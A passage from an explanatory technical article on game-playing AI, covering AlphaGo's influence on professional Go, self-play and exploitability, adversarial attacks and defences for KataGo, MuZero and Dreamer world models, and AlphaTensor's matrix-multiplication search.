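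The quality of play changed comparatively little over 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers compared the first new move in each game with all the other moves, allowing for the player and the move number.

| Change in quality after superhuman programs | Percentage points |
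|---|---|
| Moves within known sequences, and moves after the first new one | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | +1.11 |

Before 2016, the first new move scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards the gap was 0.09, so new moves were still slightly worse on average, but professionals lost very little by trying one.

Memorising the programs' moves probably does not fully explain the change in professionals' play. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has diverged from all earlier recorded games, and in replies to opponents who had just deviated from KataGo's recommendations. The rise in novelty hardly changed when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 computer moves to the database, dated just before superhuman programs arrived, so that copied moves would no longer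 count as new.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. It is harder to say how much the players' own judgement improved, because the score comes from a program of the kind that professionals now study. Players who picked up KataGo's general style would score higher even on moves that differed from its first choice. The study also compares two periods, with no control group of professionals who lacked access to the programs. The programs are still the most likely cause, because the quality of play rose suddenly after decades of little change, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether new moves caused the rise.

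### Whether this is creativity

In a statement published by Google DeepMind, Lee Sedol says that he thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw move 37, and adds, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." The case for his view is that AlphaGo found a strong move that professionals would almost never have considered. Shin and colleagues mention that earlier writers thought a program could produce new ideas by combining familiar ones or by exploring possibilities that people had overlooked. Move 37 and the chess plans that Schut and colleagues found fit this description well.

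Hassabis also calls move 37 creative, but he says true original invention would require a system to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. On this view, AlphaGo found surprising moves in a game whose rules and aim people had already chosen.

There is little disagreement here about what AlphaGo did. The two standards set different requirements, and the second is much harder to turn into an objective. A few lines of code can determine who has won a game of Go, but nobody has written an evaluator for whether a game is worth centuries of study. AlphaZero has come closest to making such a judgement, in work on chess variants that McGrath and colleagues mention in their preprint. It helped to explore how the variants would play, but the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik proposed the rule changes. Finding a new strategy counts as creative in the ordinary sense, as it would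 for a human player, but it is no evidence that a system can decide which games are worth playing.

### Why a new move survives training

Training on human games discourages new moves. Silver and colleagues trained their comparison network with a target of 1 for the move the human had played and 0 for every other move. Suppose the network gave an unusual but stronger move a probability of 90% and the human's move 10%. The policy part of the loss would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and training would reduce it by shifting probability towards the human's move, however strong the unusual move was.

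In self-play, the network is trained towards the moves that the search prefers, so a move can become more likely even if the network first gave it a probability of 1%. The program keeps playing a move if it keeps leading to wins, whether or not a person has played it. After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move, and after 47 hours it favoured a joseki (a standard corner sequence) used by professionals. It later dropped both by the same process.

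## What self-play guarantees and what it leaves untested

A program trained by self-play learns what works against itself. There is a mathematical reason to expect the same strategy to hold up against everyone else, but only in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Go, chess and two-player poker are all games of this kind.

### A strategy that cannot lose on average

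A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. If a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, an opponent who knows this strategy in advance still averages 0, whatever they play.

In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the *value of the game*, the average result when both sides play perfectly. The rules may favour one side, but a player who uses equilibrium strategies and takes each side half the time cannot lose on average. However, these strategies may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every time.

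*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

expl(π) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

J is player 1's average result, and π₁ and π₂ are the strategies the system uses as player 1 and player 2. The best possible opponent plays as player 1 in the first term and as player 2 in the second. The formula gives the average winnings of an opponent who knows the system's strategy perfectly and plays each side half the time.

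Someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Rudolph and colleagues write that in complex games, a strategy with low exploitability usually beats real opponents, because real opponents make mistakes.

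### Going round in circles

Self-play does not always lead to an equilibrium. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If the current version of a program always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the next rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time, which looks like steady progress, but exploitability stays at 1 because the right opponent can still beat each version every time.

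*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, trains each new version against the average of all the earlier ones. Starting from rock, the first ten versions play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. (When two replies are equally good, the new version takes the one the last version did not play.) The latest version still plays a single option and loses to its counter. But a player who picks one of the ten versions at random before each game plays rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, which brings the exploitability down to 0.1. Exploitability approaches zero as more versions are added. The method requires a lot of computation in large games, because every new version needs its own training run.

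AlphaStar extended this idea to StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a *league* of programs with different roles in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main agents were trained to beat the whole league and played most often against the opponents that were hardest for them to beat. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the whole league. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, and copies saved during training brought the league to almost 900 players. The final main agents rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

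A smaller experiment shows why ratings alone can mislead. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by training against a mixture of current and past opponents. But its worst win rate against any of its earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

AlphaStar also depended on human games. It began by imitating them, and its training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Without any human data, its rating in the smaller experiment was 149, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0.

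A league may not be necessary in every game of this kind. Rudolph and colleagues looked at simpler methods that use ordinary self-play but damp the changes from one version to the next. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, picks the new policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old)

Here q(a) is the value of action a, and KL again measures how far apart two policies are. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed policy ρ, such as random play, and the second keeps it close to its previous version. AlphaZero's search implicitly solves a similar problem with a single penalty. With both penalties, a rock-paper-scissors program that favours rock moves only part of the way towards paper, and the pull towards random play can make each swing smaller than the last.

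The researchers compared the methods in more than 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. One was a version of noughts and crosses in which the players cannot see each other's marks. Methods built on fictitious play and related ideas did no better than the simple damped ones.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tested plain self-play on a larger strategy game with hidden information. The program learned from wins and losses alone, with no human games and no past opponents. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results measure its strength against only two people, and an opponent playing the best response to its strategy might do much better.

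### Why hidden information breaks tree search

Tree search relies on each position having a value that does not depend on how the players reached it. This is true in chess but not in games with hidden information.

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the first player writes down a choice and the second then chooses without seeing it. At equilibrium the second player chooses at random, so all three options are worth 0 to the first player. A search that compares these values cannot rule out writing rock every time. But if the first player did that, the second would switch to paper, and the value of rock would fall to −1. The value of rock therefore depends on how often the first player writes it.

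*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), which introduced the program ReBeL, for this reason calls earlier combinations of learning and search theoretically unsound in imperfect-information games. ReBeL instead searches over *public belief states*. A public belief state consists of everything both players have seen, plus the probability of each hand each player might hold.

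*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the idea with a three-card poker game in which the first player checks, or declines to bet. Suppose the cards are a jack, a queen and a king, and each player gets one. The first player always bets with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. After a check, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Card | First player holds it | Second player holds it |
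|---|---|---|
| Jack | 40% | 30% |
| Queen | 60% | 20% |
| King | 0% | 50% |

The value network receives the whole table and the word "check". If the first player started checking with kings, the table would change, and so would the value. Because the table is part of the input, the value is well defined again, so a program can combine a value network with a search of limited depth, much as AlphaZero does. Student of Games, from 2023, has this design.

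The table needs a row for every possible hand. Two-player Texas hold'em has 1,326, which is manageable. Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, therefore used self-play without search, adding a form of damping that steers the policy towards an equilibrium. DeepMind (2022) reports that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on a large online platform, and claims that its play is very hard to exploit.

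The best human players were still stronger, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, reintroduces search without listing every arrangement. It first trains a policy and value network by damped self-play. A second network, the *belief network*, then learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from games in which the true answer is recorded.

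Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to sample plausible arrangements. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, plays on for a limited number of turns with its own policy on both sides, and averages the value network's estimates of the resulting positions. It then adjusts its policy for that one decision, using the same kind of damped step as in training, and samples a move from the adjusted policy. In the match described below, this took about 1.3 seconds a move.

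Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, and won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The researchers spread the games over three weeks, told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, and paid him extra for every win or draw. He could therefore look for a weakness and use it repeatedly, which makes the match a better test of exploitability than games against strangers. AlphaStar's official games, for example, were anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how it would fare against an opponent who could study it. The main training run for Ataraxos used roughly one five-hundredth as much computation as DeepNash's.

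### When there are more than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything against arbitrary opponents, because they can work together against the player using it. A game may also have several incompatible equilibria, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. Each works if everyone follows it, but a driver who learned one in isolation could cause a crash in a country that uses the other.

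Diplomacy has both problems. Seven players compete for control of Europe, all move at once, and usually need allies to make progress. Bakhtin and colleagues' *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned the version without conversation by starting from random play, with no human games. Since ordinary tree search is unsound when players move simultaneously, DORA calculated an approximate equilibrium for the current turn and trained its networks on the results.

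*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA, a program trained by self-play, does very well in games with copies of itself but poorly when the other six players are programs that behave like people. It had learned to cooperate and compete with players who shared its habits, and people's habits are different. More self-play would not necessarily help, because the program cannot work out people's habits from the rules of the game.

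The later work therefore adds a penalty for straying from a policy that imitates human players. This penalty has the same form as those above, with human play in place of random play. Cicero, Meta's 2022 program that negotiated with people in ordinary English, also relied on records of human games to write its messages and predict what the other players would do. AlphaZero did not need such records because a good enough strategy in a two-player zero-sum game works against any opponent.

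### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

Self-play should be most reliable in a game like Go, which has two players, no hidden information and a clear winner. But the theory covers only an idealised form of self-play, and Go has too many possible states (about 10¹⁷²) for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat a particular program. The opponent's average result against that program gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

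In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their *adversary* also used tree search and a neural network, but it played all its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to choose the move, so it planned against the opponent it faced. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

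The adversary started untrained, so it first played an early, weak version of KataGo that it had a chance of beating. It moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose, and in later stages KataGo also used more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

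They trained a second adversary against this repaired version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It also beat the original version:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move. More search helps, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer, a wait few users could accept.

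The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. Often that estimate falls only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

The adversary beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player that most amateurs can beat. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This cycle persists even though KataGo is far stronger than any person. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger.

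Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win no games. People used the method much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, with no help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players later used the same approach against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

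### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which this attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even modest search. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer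 had suggested that it might therefore judge the safety of large groups badly. The researchers trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defence:

| Defence | Simulations per move for the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
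| Self-play from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from taking stones back. All the other adversaries in the table used rings.

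The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary in most games, as long as it had at least 16 simulations a move. The new adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. The 42% came from the ninth-round adversary, which was trained for much longer. Attacks required more computation than before, but every defended program still lost regularly to a new adversary, and training that adversary often took only a small fraction of the computation spent on the program.

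### The right objective and the wrong positions

KataGo's objective was correct. The rules of Go determine who has won, and the program counted each loss to the adversary as a loss, so a better definition of winning would have made no difference. The mistake was in its value network, which rated a ring of stones as safe when the adversary was about to capture it.

The likely cause is the choice of training games. When both sides in self-play rate a ring as safe, their games rarely include the losses that would correct the estimate. The first defence supports this explanation, since a small number of relevant positions was enough to stop the original attack. Tseng and colleagues also name self-play as a likely cause, now that the vision transformer has shown the same weakness, but they cannot rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

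Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, though. The nine rounds gave KataGo many games in which rings decided the result, and it still lost when an adversary changed the rings' size or the stones inside them. People see these as minor variations and can teach a beginner to deal with all of them. KataGo learned to handle the examples without learning the general rule, so it needed more training for each new version of the attack.

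Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough variety of attacks might eventually close the gap, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation because it searches directly for situations that a program handles badly instead of training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that the damped methods used for Stratego might discover the ring attack and train the program to resist it without outside help.

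The Stratego programs did not face the same kind of test in the matches described here. Go players had used KataGo as a partner and for analysis since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before the team trained an adversary to look for one. Niemeijer had just 20 games in which to find a weakness in a Stratego program.

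## Planning with a learned model instead of given rules

KataGo misjudged rings of stones, but it always predicted the board after a move correctly, because its model was the rules of Go. Few practical problems come with an exact model. Nobody can write down rules for how every object will slide in a robot's hand, and a video game shows its player only the screen, not the rules behind it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model from its own games and runs AlphaZero's tree search inside it.

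AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a neural network for all of this. MuZero still needs a real game to play, which provides observations, rewards and the list of legal moves in the current position. People still decide which actions are available and what earns a reward.

### MuZero's three functions

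| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t) | Recent observations, such as the last 32 screens and actions in an Atari game | A hidden state, which is a large array of numbers |
| Dynamics, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k) | A hidden state and a possible action | The predicted reward and the next hidden state |
| Prediction, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k) | A hidden state | A policy and a value, as in AlphaZero |

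Here k is the number of imagined steps since the last real observation. In training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has already played and encodes the first screen with h. It then applies g five times, using the five actions it took in the game, without using the later screens. This is called *unrolling* the model.

After each imagined step, the program compares its predictions with what happened. The target for the reward is the number of points actually scored. As in AlphaZero, the policy target is the search's visit shares, and the value target in board games is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the value target combines the next ten rewards with the search's own estimate of what follows:

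z_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ⁹u_(t+10) + γ¹⁰ν_(t+10)

Here u is a real reward, ν is the value from the search, and γ = 0.997 is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. The loss sums the errors in reward, value and policy over all the steps. Training adjusts the three functions together, so an error in predicting five steps ahead also changes how h encodes the first screen.

When MuZero chooses a move, the root of its search tree is the hidden state s⁰. Each simulation follows the selection rule to a new branch, where g computes the next hidden state and f evaluates it. The backup then includes any rewards collected along the path. Because Atari scores range from tens of points to over a million, the program rescales the values in each tree to lie between 0 and 1.

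Inside the tree, the search can try illegal moves or play on after the game has ended. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined a program trained on Gomoku (five in a row) and found some branches that placed a stone on an occupied point and others that continued after one side had won. This did little harm, because the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

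### A model that ignores what does not matter

Nothing in MuZero's loss requires the hidden state to resemble the screen. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a theoretical reason why this can work. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update estimates a state's value from one step ahead:

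(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the action that π picks, and s′ is the next state.

A player is in a corridor of five squares, with a coin at the right-hand end and a lamp that flickers at random. A full model has ten states, because the lamp may be on or off whichever square the player is on. A value-equivalent model needs only five, since the lamp affects neither the coin nor the player's movement. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that older ways of learning a model take no account of how it will be used, so they may model irrelevant details like the lamp.

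The choice of policies matters too. If the only policy in the set is "always walk right", a model that wrongly predicts a second coin at the left end still qualifies, as long as the player starts to the right of that coin. A planner that considers walking left would get a wrong answer. Planning is certain to find the best policy if the model gives the right value for every policy that picks a fixed action in each state, but MuZero learns only from the games it has played.

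### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where it also used a smaller network for each position in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it in Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then allowed it up to 10 seconds a move. With these longer searches, it still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules.

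The Atari test covered 57 games. Scores are percentages on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester 100%. R2D2 and LASER, the best earlier programs at each amount of data, learned without a model:

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% |

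MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network to produce fresh training targets, so it learns more from each game.

The medians don't show that MuZero failed completely in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 points and the human tester 4,753. In Venture, it averaged 0.4 points against the tester's 1,187. Points are rare in these games, and a model that learns mainly from rewards probably learns little before the program finds any.

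The original MuZero also predicted a single next state for each action, which does not suit games of chance. Murphy describes later versions that remove some of its limits. Stochastic MuZero handles random events, as in backgammon, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous ranges of actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint.

### Dreamer learns in imagined trajectories

MuZero searches its model at every move, whereas Dreamer, a line of programs led by Danijar Hafner, uses its model only to train a policy. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which has three networks. The *world model* predicts what follows an action, the *critic* is a value function, and the *actor* is a policy.

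While the actor plays the real game, the program stores its experience and trains the world model on it. The actor and the world model then generate imagined trajectories of 16 steps, starting from stored moments. The critic estimates the rewards beyond the last step, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to better results than the critic estimated. In the real game, the actor picks each action without looking ahead. This takes little compute, but unlike MuZero, Dreamer cannot spend longer on a difficult decision.

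Dreamer's world model also has to reconstruct the image on the screen, which is wasted effort according to the principle of value equivalence. Yet in the 2023 preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues removed different training signals and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. One likely reason is that every image contains something to learn from, while rewards may be rare. The question is not settled, and *MuDreamer* (2024) proposes a version that learns without reconstruction.

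DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including robot control, Atari games and three-dimensional mazes, and trained on one graphics processor per task. It outscored MuZero with 200 million frames per Atari game, using a fraction of the computation. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that still uses tree search, had the best results with only two hours of play per game, although it restarted levels early to get more varied data.

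The best-known test was finding a diamond in Minecraft, where every game has a new, randomly generated world. The player must obtain 12 items in sequence, making tools along the way, and rewards are sparse. Hafner and colleagues report that every DreamerV3 program they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, with no human examples. Those steps equal about 58 days of play at normal speed and took nine days to run on one processor. An expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025).

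An earlier program, OpenAI's VPT, needed recordings of human players and 720 processors for nine days. The comparison somewhat favours Dreamer, because VPT worked with raw keyboard and mouse actions, while Dreamer used a simpler set of actions and a setting that made blocks easier to break. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) objects that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally. This is consistent with DreamerV3 having found diamonds, since a program that finds one during training may still fail in most games.

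Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds without playing Minecraft at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it a fixed set of recordings and trained it in three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video. Only a small part of the video has to come with a record of the player's actions.
2. The program learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards in the recordings.
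3. The policy improves through reinforcement learning in imagined trajectories, with rewards that the program itself predicts.

Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen from the pixels on the screen. Dreamer 4 was the first program to learn to do this from recorded data alone, and it used a hundredth as much data as the comparable version of VPT. Learning from recordings would be especially useful in robotics, where a half-trained policy can damage the robot or its surroundings.

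### Small errors over a long plan

Suppose a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will then predict every step correctly in 95% of 5-step plans, 85% of 16-step plans and 37% of 100-step plans. In practice, accuracy can fall faster, because each prediction is the input to the next and a wrong state makes further mistakes more likely.

Guei and colleagues examined this in MuZero by training versions with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures blurred over 20 imagined moves but still roughly followed the game. In three Atari games, the pictures matched the real screens for about five steps, the length used in training, and then got much worse. Small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, often blurred or disappeared.

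In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's model falls short of value equivalence even for the policy that produced its training data, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the model value equivalent. They trained 80 programs on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave. The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily with the length of the sequence.

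The model was less accurate on behaviour it had rarely seen. When He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the program was to choose it, the less likely sequences had larger errors. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same program learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model gives it a low value.

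### One overrated branch among fifty

A learned model can also overestimate a bad plan, and a planner that picks the highest-valued plan will tend to choose it. Suppose a delivery robot can choose among 50 routes, and its model predicts each route's chance of success. The predictions are correct for 49 of the routes, the best of which has a 70% chance. The last route leads through a glass door that the model treats as open space, so the model predicts a 90% chance when the true chance is zero. The planner therefore chooses the route through the door over the one with a 70% chance.

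The average error over the 50 routes is only 1.8 percentage points, so the model looks accurate. A robot that chose a route at random would hit the door one time in fifty, but a robot that compares all the routes and picks the one with the best predicted result hits it every time.

When a learned model mispredicts what follows a move, more search does not help, because every simulation of that move relies on the same wrong prediction. When AlphaZero overrates a position, a deeper search can expose the mistake because it uses the game's actual rules. MuZero's search uses only the learned model, so it lacks this check. Averaging many estimates helps only when some are too high and others too low. Guei and colleagues found that this was often the case in Go, where longer searches kept improving play. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

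The policy gives some protection, because the search is slower to visit a branch with a low prior. If the robot has learned to prefer familiar routes, its search may end before it tries the glass door.

He and colleagues tested this protection by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model. Search then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than search with the exact rules. They concluded that MuZero's policy keeps the search in states where the model is accurate. MuZero can therefore play well with a model that would be unreliable in unfamiliar states. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) also examines a strong player with a weak model.

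### Keeping the planner where the model is right

The simplest way to limit compounding model errors is to simulate fewer steps and use a value function to estimate the rewards after that. Dreamer, for example, simulates 16 steps. Shortening the simulation makes the plan depend more on the value function, which can also be wrong.

Training can also make the predictions drift less. EfficientZero adds a penalty, (s_(t+1) − g(s_t, a_t))², for any difference between the hidden state it predicts and the one it encodes from the next real screen. Guei and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind made the decoded pictures of Breakout much clearer but had no consistent effect on the program's scores. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the earlier frames when it generates new ones, which makes it less sensitive to its own small mistakes.

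Uncertainty estimates address the overrated branch more directly. The robot's designers could train five models from different starting points and compare their predictions. If the models' estimates of the chance of success through the glass door are 90%, 20%, 10%, 80% and 0%, the average is 40%, which is below the best route's 70%. Subtracting the standard deviation, a measure of how much the predictions differ, lowers it to about 3%. This works only if the predictions differ, and five models trained on the same data, none of it showing a glass door, may all make the same mistake.

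Other methods send the program to places where its model is uncertain, to collect data there. Fresh experience can correct an overrated plan, because the robot tries the route, hits the door, and adds the failure to its training data. MuZero and DreamerV3 both keep playing the real game as they learn, so their planning mistakes become training examples. In a video game these mistakes only take up time, but a real robot may break a door each time it makes one.

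Dreamer 4 cannot test its plans during training, so it uses the kind of penalty used in Diplomacy to keep the policy close to the recorded players' behaviour. The policy can still improve on those players, but an error in the world model remains until someone supplies new recordings.

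## Turning a scientific problem into a game

MuZero and Dreamer have to learn a model of the world they act in. In mathematics and computer programming, the rules are often exact, so a program can calculate what every action does. Once someone has rewritten such a problem as a game, AlphaZero's method works much as it does in chess.

### What a person has to supply

The game needs a state, a set of legal moves, a condition that ends it and an exact score. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, give an example using graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Suppose a mathematician conjectures that a certain inequality holds for every graph. The state is a graph, a move adds or deletes a line, and the score measures how far the graph violates the inequality. The game can stop as soon as the program finds a violation, because one violation disproves the conjecture.

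Three DeepMind systems follow this recipe. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev for fast sorting programs, and AlphaProof for mathematical proofs.

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | What remains of a cube of numbers | The program so far, with the contents of memory | What the prover may assume and still has to prove |
| Move | Subtract one simple piece | Add one instruction | Apply one proof step |
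| End | Nothing remains, or the moves run out | The moves run out | A verified proof, or the time runs out |
| Score | −1 per move | Correctness and speed | −1 per step |

### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Let C be the product of two 2×2 matrices A and B, with the entries of each matrix numbered row by row, so that A contains a₁ to a₄. The standard method computes c₁ as a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, which takes two multiplications. The other three entries also take two each, for a total of eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications. The reduction matters most for large matrices, because a program can split them into blocks and apply his method repeatedly to the blocks. The work for an N×N matrix then grows roughly as N^2.81 instead of N³.

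Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such tricks into a single-player game. It starts from a *tensor*, which for 2×2 matrices is a cube of 4×4×4 cells. The cell for aᵢ, bⱼ and cₖ holds 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ, and 0 otherwise. In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts their product from every cell:

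S(i, j, k) ← S(i, j, k) − uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ

Each move stands for one multiplication. The lists u and v give the two sums to multiply, and w gives the entries of C that receive the result. Once every cell is zero, the moves add up to the original tensor, so together they form a correct algorithm. Strassen's method is a seven-move solution:

| Move | Sum from A (u) | Sum from B (v) | Add the product to (w) |
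|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ + a₄ | b₁ + b₄ | c₁ and c₄ |
| 2 | a₃ + a₄ | b₁ | c₃ and, with a minus sign, c₄ |
| 3 | a₁ | b₂ − b₄ | c₂ and c₄ |
| 4 | a₄ | b₃ − b₁ | c₁ and c₃ |
| 5 | a₁ + a₂ | b₄ | c₂ and, with a minus sign, c₁ |
| 6 | a₃ − a₁ | b₁ + b₂ | c₄ |
| 7 | a₂ − a₄ | b₃ + b₄ | c₁ |

For c₂, moves 3 and 5 give a₁(b₂ − b₄) + (a₁ + a₂)b₄ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, as required.

The obvious way to play, clearing one cell at a time, takes eight moves. Strassen's first move clears two cells but puts −1 in six empty ones, raising the number of non-zero cells from 8 to 12, so a player who judged positions by that number would never start with it. The number returns to 8 only after the fifth move, and the last two moves clear four cells each.

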